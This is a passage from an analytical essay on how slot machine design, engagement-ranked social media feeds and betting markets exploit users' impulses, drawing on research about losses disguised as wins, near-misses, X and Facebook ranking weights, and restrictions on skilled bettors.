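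| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

Someone who plays all 15 lines hears winning sounds on about a third of spins, but gets back at least the full stake on only one spin in seven. The other spins with winning sounds return only part of the stake. These partial refunds are harmless in themselves. Spreading $1 over 20 lines makes results vary less than betting it all on one, for the same average loss, and a careful person might well prefer that. If anything here exploits players, it is the winning sounds that play when they have lost money.

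Dixon and colleagues measured heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when people become aroused and sweat, in 40 students who had not played a casino slot machine in the past year. The students played a real Lobstermania machine with the researchers' money. Their skin conductance responded about as strongly to disguised losses as to real wins, and more strongly than to plain losses, but their hearts slowed noticeably only after real wins.

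In a larger experiment, Dixon, Collins and colleagues had 157 people play 300 spins on a simulator (*Using Sound to Unmask Losses Disguised as Wins in Multiline Slot Machines*, 2015). One group heard the usual winning sounds after disguised losses, another heard nothing, and a third heard a negative sound after every loss, disguised or not. Participants then classified 20 results as wins or losses and estimated how often they had won more than they staked.

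With the usual sounds, most people called the disguised losses wins and overestimated how often they had won. With the negative sound, most people classified them correctly and estimated their wins fairly accurately. Removing the sound made little difference, perhaps because the symbols still flashed. The bodily measurements contradicted the earlier ones. This time skin conductance after a disguised loss resembled that after a plain loss, while the heart slowed as it did after a win. The case that people mistake disguised losses for wins therefore rests on what players report, and that evidence is good. Barton and colleagues list five studies in which disguised losses led players to overestimate their wins.

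It is harder to show that the mistake makes people gamble more. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, timed how long 73 students waited before the next spin. People usually pause longer after a win. When a negative sound followed the disguised losses, the students moved on sooner, more as they did after plain losses. This change in behaviour was small, and by itself it would slightly speed up the game. Scarfe and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people could stop whenever they liked after 100 spins. High-risk gamblers continued longest when the game had a moderate number of disguised losses, rather than few or many.

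The largest body of evidence comes from real gambling, in an analysis of 8,636 accounts at Norway's state-owned gambling company that Myles, Carter and colleagues (2024) cite in *Losses disguised as wins evoke the reward positivity event-related potential*. Players were more likely to end a session after a plain loss than after a disguised one. The celebratory sounds that accompany a disguised loss may have kept them playing. But some people stop because they have run out of money, and nobody runs out on a spin that has just paid something back, so part of the difference would appear even if the sounds had no effect.

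Some slot machine designers understood that players could feel they were winning while they lost money. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll interviewed several designers, and Dixon and colleagues quote two of them. Randy Adams of Anchor Gaming said that players have the impression of winning all the time when they are really "putting 25 in and winning 15 back". Nathan Leland of Silicon Gaming said that "positive reinforcement hides loss". These remarks don't establish that the industry introduced betting on many lines to produce this effect.

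### Near-misses

A near-miss is a losing result that looks close to a winning one, such as two jackpot symbols on the line and a third just above it. Some near-misses would happen on any machine, but virtual reels let designers produce more of them. In Harrigan's sample game, the first reel has two top symbols, each with a blank above and below it. The designer gave each top symbol one virtual stop and each of the blanks beside it four. A top symbol therefore lands just above or below the line eight times as often as on it, compared with twice as often if all positions were equally likely. The need to make jackpots rare does not explain this pattern, because the other blanks on the reel have only one or two virtual stops each.

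Harrigan and Dixon found the same technique in both of the physical-reel games whose PAR sheets they obtained. Lobstermania gets a similar result by spreading lobsters unevenly across its reels. Its bonus round starts when lobsters line up on the first three reels, which have two, five and six lobsters respectively, so players often see lobsters on the second and third reels but not on the first.

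The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot encourages people to keep playing, at no cost to the machine's owner. This may be because a near miss feels like progress, as it would in a game of skill. A basketball player whose shots are getting closer to the hoop is improving and should keep practising, but a slot machine player who nearly wins has learned nothing about the next spin.

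Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, tested this with a simple two-reel game. On each turn, either the player or the computer chose one of six pictures on the left reel, then the right reel spun. If it stopped on the chosen picture, which happened one time in six, the player won 50 pence. Two times in six, it stopped one place away.

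The 40 players rated these near-misses as less pleasant than other losses, yet said they had a stronger desire to keep playing after them. This held only when they had chosen the picture themselves, and it came mainly from spins in which the picture stopped just past the winning position. Clark and colleagues also scanned the brains of 15 other people as they played the game. Near-misses increased activity in some of the areas that responded to wins, including the ventral striatum, which is involved in processing rewards.

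Barton and colleagues reviewed 51 experiments, 41 of them on near-misses, and found fairly consistent evidence that near-misses arouse people and make them want to play. The evidence on how near-misses affect actual gambling was much less consistent. Three studies found that near-misses lengthened sessions, while three others found no effect on how many times people played. One study found that people bet more after a near-miss, one found that they bet less, and one found no difference. The experiments differed too much for Barton and colleagues to combine the results into a single estimate.

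Pisklak and colleagues found serious problems with two of the three studies that reported longer sessions. In one, by Kassinove and Schare, people played a game in which 15%, 30% or 45% of spins were near-misses. The researchers then removed all wins and near-misses and counted how many more times people played. The 30% group averaged 10.3 more spins, compared with 5.9 and 6.7 in the other groups, and researchers have often cited 30% as the ideal rate since. But the standard deviation in that group was 11.5 spins, so a few very persistent people could have produced the whole difference. In the other study, by Côté and colleagues, a near-miss came before every win during the first part of the game. There were 12 near-misses and nine wins, so people who kept playing after a near-miss had correctly learned that it was followed by a win 75% of the time.

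In their own experiments, Pisklak and colleagues found that near-misses did not make pigeons or people persist for longer, but their method may be too insensitive to detect an effect. In a further test, they taught pigeons to associate a picture on a reel with food. The birds clearly learned the association, but the picture did not keep them responding once the food stopped. A near-miss could therefore fail the same test and still have some effect on gamblers.

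More recent work supports the near-miss effect. In *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling*, Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024) registered their predictions and then ran a series of experiments with 148 to 172 participants each. People playing an online simulator reported a stronger desire to continue after near-misses than after other losses. They also started the next spin sooner and bet more on it. If people do the same on real machines, near-misses cost them money even when they don't play for longer.

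Contrary to one prediction, participants found near-misses more pleasant than other losses, the reverse of what Clark and colleagues had reported. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same result. It is therefore doubtful that frustration keeps people playing. Results may also differ between games. *Scratch Card Near-Miss Outcomes Increase the Urge to Gamble*, another preregistered study, found that near-misses increased the urge to gamble but had no effect on further gambling.

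Designers have deliberately put near-misses into games for decades. There is reasonably good evidence that near-misses affect how people feel and how they place their next bet, but much less evidence that they keep people at the machine for hours.

### Unpredictable rewards and speed

Slot machines pay out at unpredictable intervals. Psychologists have known since Skinner that this kind of reward makes animals and people respond quickly and persist long after the rewards stop. The finding is solid, but it applies to every game of chance, including lotteries, so it doesn't fully explain why people play slot machines for hours at a time when few buy lottery tickets that way.

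Designers have added a second layer of rewards. In Lobstermania, the bonus round accounts for over a fifth of all winnings. Someone who spins every three seconds will wait about 86 minutes for it on average if they play one line, but less than six if they play all 15. In the bonus round, players choose among floating buoys with prizes inside. A table in the software determines what they win, but choosing may give them a sense of control, and near-misses motivated people in Clark and colleagues' experiment when they had one.

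More obviously, faster games increase players' average losses per hour. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, which discusses Schüll's work, games became three to four times faster when buttons replaced levers and screens replaced reels. Harrigan and Dixon timed the Ontario games and counted about 600 spins an hour on the machines with physical reels and 1,200 on the video machines. Pressing the button again stops the reels early, which doesn't affect the result but roughly doubles the pace to 2,400. At $1 a spin and a payback of 92.5%, the average hourly loss is $45 at 600 spins an hour, $90 at 1,200 and $180 at 2,400.

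Faster machines increase losses for people who decide how long to play but not how much to lose, and explaining this takes no psychological theory. Someone who brings $50 and goes home when it's gone will lose the same $50 on a fast machine, just sooner. Faster machines therefore cost the most for people who keep putting in more money than they planned.

### How the industry learned what works

Schüll studied gambling in Las Vegas for more than fifteen years and reported the results in *Addiction by Design* (2012). Up to three hundred people may work on a single game, including mathematicians, graphic artists, script writers and engineers. In Schüll's account, their aim fits what many regular players want. As the podcast 99% Invisible summarises it, these players hope to win mainly so that they can keep playing. They want to be in an absorbed state they call "the zone", in which they lose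 track of time and of themselves. They find anything that interrupts this state a nuisance, and designers have removed such interruptions.

If this is right, false beliefs may matter less than the laboratory studies suggest. A player who wants to stay in the zone might not care that most of the wins the machine celebrates are actually losses. They may be getting exactly what they came for, or they may plan to play for half an hour each time and leave at midnight with an empty account. The second would be a failure of self-control, and removing the winning sounds from losses would do little to prevent it.

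For a long time, casinos found out what worked by trial and error. Managers would move a bank of machines or widen an entrance and see what happened, or simulate the change using notes from observers on the casino floor (Schüll, *The Touch-point Collective*, 2012). In the mid-1980s, casinos began copying the reward schemes of airlines and credit card companies. Customers who gamble with a player card collect points, and the casino records the size of every bet, their wins and losses, how fast they press the button, and what they eat and drink. Nearly 70% of American casino customers used such cards when Schüll wrote. The Harrah's chain divided its customers into 90 groups and marketed to each one differently.

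The records could reveal patterns that nobody had thought to look for. At one casino, software that mapped play by age and sex showed that women under thirty left their machines at the same time every evening and men over fifty took their seats. The men were coming out of a nearby show and pestering the women. The managers set up a separate area with the women's favourite machines, and profits rose above their earlier level. This change made the casino more money by giving customers something they would have asked for, but the same data could equally have led it to a practice that customers would have hated if they had understood it.

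Firms don't always know why a design earns more. An account of a visit to the manufacturer Bally, reposted by Low (2015), describes a machine with a curved screen. Trask, a guide at Bally, claimed that people played the same games 30 to 80% more on it, but when asked why, could only suggest that it looked cool. The figure is the manufacturer's own promotional claim, but a casino that regularly replaced its lowest-earning machines would end up with features like this one, whatever the reason they worked. By contrast, someone had to decide to put four virtual stops on each blank beside the jackpot symbol.

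Casinos can also adjust machines to the people playing them. Schüll describes systems that download games from a central server, so managers can change the theme, bet size or payback as the crowd changes. They could enlarge the text before elderly customers arrived, which would help those customers, but they could also lower the payback when the crowd seemed unlikely to notice.

A business that uses revenue to guide its decisions will learn most from the customers who provide most of it. Harrigan and Dixon cite an estimate that problem gamblers provided about 60% of Ontario's slot machine revenue, compared with 22% of revenue from casino table games. If that is even roughly right, a casino that keeps whatever earns the most is mostly fitting its machines to people who already struggle to stop, even if its managers don't intend to.

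## What did social media feeds learn from clicks, replies and watch time?

A social media company can rearrange its product for each user every time they open the app, while a casino arranges its floor for a crowd. Software decides which of thousands of recent posts each user sees first. Most large platforms use engagement as their proxy objective, ranking posts by the likes, replies and viewing time they are likely to get.

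### How a feed ranks posts

X, known as Twitter until July 2023, has published unusually detailed information about its ranking. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained the basic method in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Models trained on users' past behaviour predict how likely a person is to like, reply to or repost a given post, among other actions. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company's staff choose, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by their totals.

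X published a new set of weights in August 2026, and *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the main ones. The table applies five of them to two invented posts. Post A explains how to prune an apple tree, and Post B says that anyone who keeps a cat indoors is cruel.

| Action | Weight | Chance for A | Points for A | Chance for B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
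| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Total | | | 0.109 | | 0.244 |

Post B gets more than twice as many points, although readers are five times as likely to like post A. Nearly all of post B's points come from replies, and an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one.

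X also subtracts points for signs of dislike. In August, tapping "not interested" had a weight of −43.2, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code by a user named Mick. Post B would drop below post A if about three more readers in a thousand were likely to tap that button. The formula can hold back a post that annoys people, but only if enough of them press the button, and many may prefer to argue.

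*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's guide to X's August code, explains that the weights apply to the predicted probabilities of actions, not to actions that have already happened. They partly compensate for how rare some actions are, since a prediction of 0.1% would hardly affect the total without a large weight. So although a reply has ten times the weight of a like, this doesn't mean that X values one reply as much as ten likes. The full formula combines about sixty predictions, and further steps adjust the score, for example by taking 25% off the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

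Some of the predictions are about things people do without deciding to. In 2023, Narayanan was pleased that Twitter did not appear to count whether someone pauses over a post while scrolling, because counting pauses favours material that people can't help staring at but would never share. The August 2026 formula gives 0.004 points for each second a person is likely to spend looking at a post. Ten seconds would add 0.04 points, almost as much as post A earned from likes.

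Published weights aren't enough to determine which posts rank highest, because ranking also depends on the trained models. Narayanan notes that Twitter could not release those models without violating its users' privacy, so researchers have had to collect real feeds instead.

### What Twitter's algorithm picked

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order.

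People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any system, so the researchers needed the comparison with the latest tweets to measure what the algorithm added to people's own choices. The table shows the differences in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a moderate one.

| Participants' ratings | Algorithm's picks compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
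| Author is angry (all tweets) | +0.47 |
| Author is angry (political tweets) | +0.75 |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

The algorithm's picks made people angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also slightly happier. Overall, people liked these picks a little better than the latest tweets, except for the political ones, which they said they wanted fewer of. Yet Twitter had found in its own tests that users spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one.

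Participants may have understated in their ratings how much they enjoy political quarrels, because they wanted to seem above them. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the study captured each feed only at single moments. Still, the study is better evidence than a correlation between anger and popularity, because it separates what the algorithm selected from what users chose themselves.

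Milli and colleagues then tried ranking tweets by stated preference. They gave each tweet 1 point if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the top ten of roughly twenty. The new feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's, but almost all of the reduction came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

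Asking people what they want could therefore leave them in an echo chamber, but this is not inevitable. There were only twenty tweets to choose from, and half had been picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to promote. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side.

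A person may want some balance in a feed without wanting any particular post from the other side. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, participants judged the mix of views across a whole feed rather than each post separately. A formula that scores posts one at a time and sorts them will miss this preference for balance, whether the scores come from clicks or surveys.

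### Replies from people who disagree

A more recent study of X suggests that replies are a large part of the problem. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. The users filled in a standard questionnaire on 19 personal values, such as tolerance and hedonism. The study compared those values with the ones expressed in posts from accounts the users followed and in the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm fills.

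Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, but X's algorithm was more likely to promote posts that did not. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of participants' interactions. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they often replied to posts that conflicted with their values. The algorithm seemed to give replies extra weight, and so showed people more posts like the ones they had replied to. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, but the researchers could not determine why.

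The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. But its explanation fits the published formula, in which a few replies can outweigh many likes. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, said that platforms mistake angry engagement for a wish to see more of the same.

This may often be right, but people sometimes want to see posts that conflict with their values. Some enjoy an argument, and others feel they should answer claims they find harmful. Milli and colleagues asked people directly whether they wanted more of each kind of tweet, and the answers are better evidence of an exploit than a mismatch in values is.

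In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people rank their feeds by chosen values, using a slider for each. The average correlation between the resulting order and the engagement ranking was 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The engagement ranking was therefore nearly unrelated to those values, rather than opposed to them. Participants had some trouble recognising the feed they had designed, succeeding 72.6% of the time when they had set one value and 61.5% when they had set several.

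X has since changed how it treats replies. In the first weights that Twitter published in 2023, a reply had 27 times the weight of a retweet and 54 times the weight of a like, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. In August 2026, a reply had 10 times the weight of a like. Nikita Bier, a former head of product at X, told critics of the study that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts written to make people angry, and that the company knew it. X had recently raised the weight on replies to friends' posts, and Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He called the change a 15-fold boost, but the published code adds 15 points to the usual 5, and only for original posts by people who follow each other.

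The company has also tried to stop people who post from exploiting the formula. Bier said that replies no longer count towards the money X pays creators. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) describes this change as aimed at groups who reply to one another for profit. According to Mick, X began checking in early December 2026 whether posts were labelled as fishing for replies. X says posts with this label earn no points for predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm that this rule was already in force.

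### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook's staff had encountered much the same problem years earlier. In January 2018, the company announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. It said the change would be good for users' wellbeing, arguing that talking to people is better than passively watching videos. Internal documents later showed that staff were also worried that people were commenting and posting less.

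*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Wall Street Journal, 2021) described the new weights, based on documents copied by the former employee Frances Haugen. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. Interactions between people who were close counted more.

Publishers and political parties began posting more of what now did well. Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team believed it had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Parties elsewhere in Europe complained that the change to the feed pushed them towards attacks. Staff also found that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. They proposed giving less credit to posts likely to be widely reshared, and the company did so for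 civic and health topics. According to an internal note from 2020, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, did not want to extend this to other topics if it would materially reduce the interactions the company was trying to increase.

If the Polish party's estimate is right, the formula changed what people wrote as well as the order in which others saw it. An audit like Milli and colleagues' would miss this effect, because the extra attacks would show up in the chronological feed too. But the party made the estimate itself, and politicians have other reasons to post attacks. In response to the reports, Facebook said that political division had been growing long before it changed the formula.

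The emoji reactions provide a clearer test. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), a Washington Post report on the same documents, says that Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The company reduced the weight on the angry emoji in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing material. Their activity on Facebook did not fall, so the weight had apparently made the feed worse for years without earning the company anything.

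### When impulse looks like interest

Someone who spends an hour on an app may have enjoyed it or may have been unable to stop. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan modeled this problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, each user has an impulsive self that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a reflective self that weighs whether the time is well spent. The impulsive self sometimes keeps scrolling before the reflective self can intervene.

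A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this misleads a platform. Suppose someone opens an app to read a friend's news, which is worth 10 cents to their reflective self. Every further post wastes a cent's worth of their time. After each post, there is a probability p that impulse carries them on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self takes over and closes the app. The expected number of further posts is

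p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p)

If p is 0.8, the person reads four more posts on average and gains 6 cents. If the platform then makes its posts harder to resist and p rises to 0.9, the person reads nine more posts on average but gains only 1 cent. In an A/B test, posts read per visit would double from five to ten, so the platform would adopt the change.

If p rises again to 0.95, the person reads 19 further posts and loses 9 cents per visit. Someone who foresees this will stop opening the app, and engagement will collapse. A short test might miss the collapse, because people need time to learn that they lose from each visit and to stop using the app. Someone who doesn't foresee the loss may keep opening the app and losing 9 cents each time.

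Another app might double its reading time because its posts are twice as interesting, and its engagement figures would look just as good. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend looking specifically for evidence about the reflective self. Return visits are more informative than time spent, since opening an app is usually more deliberate than scrolling to the next post. Kohavi and colleagues similarly advise judging Bing by sessions per user. Milli and colleagues mention a recommendation system by Agarwal and colleagues that uses return visits for this purpose. But people also open apps out of habit, so return visits are an imperfect guide too.

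The model also implies that some signals are worse than others. People can watch a video to the end without making any decision, whereas they make several to copy a link and send it to a friend. TikTok's algorithm was reported in 2021 to predict how long people would watch each video. A reply is harder to classify because it takes effort but may be written in anger.

### How much use comes from poor self-control?

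The best estimate of how often the impulsive self wins in the two-selves model comes from the phone experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who attributed 31% of participants' social media use to self-control problems. They offered people a tool for setting time limits. For three weeks, they also paid randomly chosen participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of social media, browsers and YouTube.

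Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, it was 19 minutes a day below that of people not offered payments, and three weeks later it was 12 minutes below. This suggests that the apps are habit-forming, since people who used them less for a while then wanted them less. Whether this amounts to addiction is a separate dispute. Participants allowed for the habit when they predicted their own use, but seem to have mostly ignored it in practice. They knew about the payments in advance and could have made the later cuts easier by cutting back early, but there was no clear drop in their use before the payments began.

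Habit helps explain why the estimate of 31% is about twice the 16% reduction that people achieved with the time limits. A person who gives in today is more tempted tomorrow, so the effect of removing temptation altogether would build up over time. The time limits also did less because people could set loose ones or none. The 31% depends on the economists' model of temptation and habit, so it is less certain than the measured effects of the limits and payments.

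If the estimate is roughly right, a large minority of the behaviour that feeds learn from is behaviour people regret. However, the experiment did not vary how the apps ranked posts, and nobody knows how much of the 31% is due to ranking. People would presumably have some trouble putting down a phone even if it showed only messages from friends.

### Do feeds change people's politics?

The largest experiments found little sign that engagement ranking drives people apart, though many critics have claimed it does. This evidence on political attitudes doesn't settle whether feeds exploit people, because a feed can waste someone's evening without affecting their opinions.

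During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to change the feeds of consenting users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. These people spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge, their views on issues and their dislike of the other party did not change significantly. One companion experiment removed reshared posts and another reduced content from like-minded sources, and neither had a detectable effect on political attitudes.

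Small samples are unlikely to explain these results. When Brady planned a similar experiment with 1,600 users of Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, a referee objected that it could detect only effects of about 0.10 standard deviations or more. In the review file for Brady's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the referee notes that an earlier study with one of the larger effects on dislike between parties had found just 0.03 to 0.06. The Meta experiments were more than ten times as large as Brady's, so they had a much better chance of detecting an effect that small.

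The experiment by Guess and colleagues has other limitations. In a 2024 letter to the journal Science, Bagchi and colleagues showed that Facebook had made emergency changes around the election that reduced untrustworthy news in its standard feed. For part of the study, Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. The participants had also used ranked feeds for years, and three months without one may not undo what they had learned or change which accounts they followed. An experiment on individual users also could not remove the incentive for politicians and publishers to write angry posts.

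Later experiments on X did find effects on attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the feeds of about 1,200 users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The change was small, but it came from altering one kind of post for ten days. The researchers did not measure how long the effect lasted.

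In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged with X. They also moved towards conservative positions on some questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

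One likely reason is that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the users returned to the chronological feed. This could explain why the Meta experiments, which only switched ranking off, found so little. It also means that a chronological feed is not a clean comparison, because past ranking helped decide whose posts appear in it. But like the earlier work, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on or off did not significantly change how much people disliked the other party.

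## How far did competition limit these practices?

Competition could protect people from their own mistakes, because a rival can offer better odds or a calmer feed and win over customers who are getting a bad deal. In betting, people who know the true chances can also bet against a distorted price, so the bookmaker loses money by keeping it.

Betting against bad prices can limit overcharging even when bookmakers have few rivals. Strumpf (2003), in *Illegal Sports Bookmakers*, used records that the authorities had seized from bookmakers in and around New York. Most of them served only a few neighbourhoods, and Strumpf estimates that they had about as much power over prices as firms with two competitors. Yet their odds followed those of the legal bookmakers in Nevada almost exactly. Strumpf attributes this to customers being able to bet on either team. If the odds are too low on one team, they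 are too generous on the other, and someone will take the generous side. The bookmakers could overcharge only people who would never switch sides, such as the Yankees fans, who paid an extra 4.2 cents per dollar.

Parlays lack this protection. A sportsbook sells them but doesn't normally let customers bet against them, so customers can't profit when one is overpriced.

### Betting exchanges

On a betting exchange, customers bet against each other, and the company that runs it takes a commission on winnings. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Whelan, 2026) describes an example from Betfair, the largest exchange. Before a football match between Germany and Italy in March 2025, a customer could back Italy at odds of 4.3, so a £1 stake would return £4.30 if Italy won. Of that, £3.30 would come from a customer who had offered to bet against Italy. Someone who wanted better odds could ask for 4.4 and wait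 to see if anyone accepted.

Whelan found no detectable bias in Betfair's pre-kick-off odds on 200,622 matches from 2022 to 2024. People who accepted an existing offer lost 2.5% on average, commission included, while people who made the offers gained 0.6%. Competition between exchanges seems to have lowered the commission. Betfair's base rate used to be 5%, but two competitors charged 2%, and Betfair now charges 2% as well.

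Prices get much worse late in a match. With about 87 minutes played, people who accepted offers on the least likely tenth of bets lost around 70% of their money, and people who had offered to back longshots did almost as badly. Whelan suggests that excitement and haste distort people's judgement, since a lasting taste for longshots would also show up before kick-off.

Other traders have a reason to take the other side of these bets, but doing so ties up a lot of money for a small gain. Suppose the odds on a late comeback are 50, which implies a 2% chance. If backers lose 70% on average, the true chance is only 0.6%. Someone who bets against the comeback risks £49 to win £1, and gains 70 pence on average before commission, or 1.4% of the money at risk. One comeback costs them as much as they win from 49 successful bets. Still, 1.4% in a few minutes is a good return. Whelan found that people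 could make small profits in the second half just by accepting offers on likely winners, and that these profits had not disappeared after three years of trading.

Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, reports an even sharper distortion on Kalshi, an American prediction market. In the last ten minutes of ice hockey games, contracts that cost between 10 and 40 cents almost never paid out their $1. Part of this is probably an artefact of counting back from the end of the game. When a team equalises late, the game goes into overtime, so trades made just before the goal often fall outside the last ten minutes. Whelan avoided this problem by counting forward from kick-off.

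### Restrictions on customers who win

A bookmaker, unlike an exchange, can turn away people who exploit mistakes in its odds. In early 2025, Britain's Gambling Commission asked large online bookmakers for data on almost 15 million accounts. The bookmakers had restricted 643,779 of them (about 4.3%), most often by cutting the maximum stake, according to SBC News (2025). The trade site InGame reports that 22% of the restricted accounts were limited to less than 1% of a normal bet. Bookmakers had closed about half of the restricted accounts, according to the law firm Wiggin.

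About 25% of all active accounts had made a profit over their lifetime, compared with 47% of the restricted ones. These figures imply that bookmakers had restricted about 8% of profitable accounts and 3% of the others. Most winners therefore avoid restrictions, probably because most have just been lucky and the bookmaker expects to win the money back. Serious bettors seem to be restricted more often. Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* cites the newspaper's own survey, in which 31.8% of respondents reported a restriction within the past year, though people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

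Staff at the Massachusetts regulator measured customers' skill by whether they beat the closing line, which is a better measure than profit. Beating the closing line means getting better odds than those on offer when betting closes. Someone who does this regularly tends to spot mistakes before the bookmaker corrects them. A memo in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) reports that customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have had their betting limits lowered, while those who did not were more likely to have had them raised. Customers with raised limits were also far more likely to be VIPs.

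Massachusetts bookmakers had limited only 0.64% of accounts by December 2024, but 70% of those accounts could bet less than a quarter of the standard maximum. Over the next six months, most customers' limits stayed the same, even when their record against the closing line had changed a lot.

A few skilled customers can correct a price if they can bet large sums. If a bookmaker cuts a skilled customer's limit from $1,000 to $10, it can leave a distorted price in place at little cost. Restrictions therefore let bookmakers shade a point spread further, since a customer who wins more than 52.4% of the time can't win much from them at $10 a bet. Bookmakers can still learn from these small bets and adjust their odds, so their prices needn't all get worse. But they can then choose whether to correct a mistake that costs their other customers money.

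*Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited* (Dorson, 2025) reports that a consultant told the regulator the "best solution" is to let in exchanges, prediction markets and bookmakers that welcome skilled bettors. The growth of parlays on Kalshi, a prediction market, suggests that this may do little to help other bettors.

### Parlays on a prediction market

Kalshi's customers trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a 30% chance. Kalshi introduced parlays, which it calls combos, in September 2025. Gouker (2026) reports in *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* that they made up about $68 billion of the company's roughly $142 billion in trading volume in the third quarter of 2026. That volume counts each contract at the $1 it might pay, so the figure for cheap parlays is larger than the amount people staked on them.

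Sports Illustrated's *Who Is Really Winning on Kalshi Parlays According to the Data* explains that ordinary customers can't set their own prices for parlays. They choose the legs, professional trading firms reply with quotes, and they accept or decline.

Kalshi's parlays are cheaper than sportsbooks' by the usual measure, the hold. *Prediction Market Parlays Have Lower Margins Than Sportsbooks* (O'Boyle, 2026) gives a hold of 13% on Kalshi and 18.5% at sportsbooks. But someone who accepts a quote on Kalshi may be betting either that the parlay wins or that it loses. Many of those who bet against parlays are experienced traders who pay a high price for a small but likely profit.

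The trade publication Gambling Insider separated the two groups' results for two weeks in July 2026, as summarised in ON360's *Kalshi Parlay Bettors Losing Far More Than Headline $294M Figure Suggests* (2026). Parlay buyers staked $226 million and lost $79 million, while people on the other side staked $204 million and won $43 million. The table shows these results alongside longer-run totals from Sports Illustrated and from EconoTimes' *Kalshi Parlay Fees Estimated at $400 Million, Net Losses About $609 Million* (2026).

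| Parlay bets | Period | Kalshi's fees | Loss per $1 staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, everyone who accepted a quote | January–April 2026 | Included | 15 cents |
| Kalshi, overall net losses | September 2025–early November 2026 | Included | 14 cents |
| Kalshi, everyone who accepted a quote | 14–27 July 2026 | Not included | 8.4 cents |
| Kalshi, buyers only | 14–27 July 2026 | Not included | 35 cents |
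| Kalshi, buyers only, without the World Cup final | 14–27 July 2026 | Not included | 16.6 cents |
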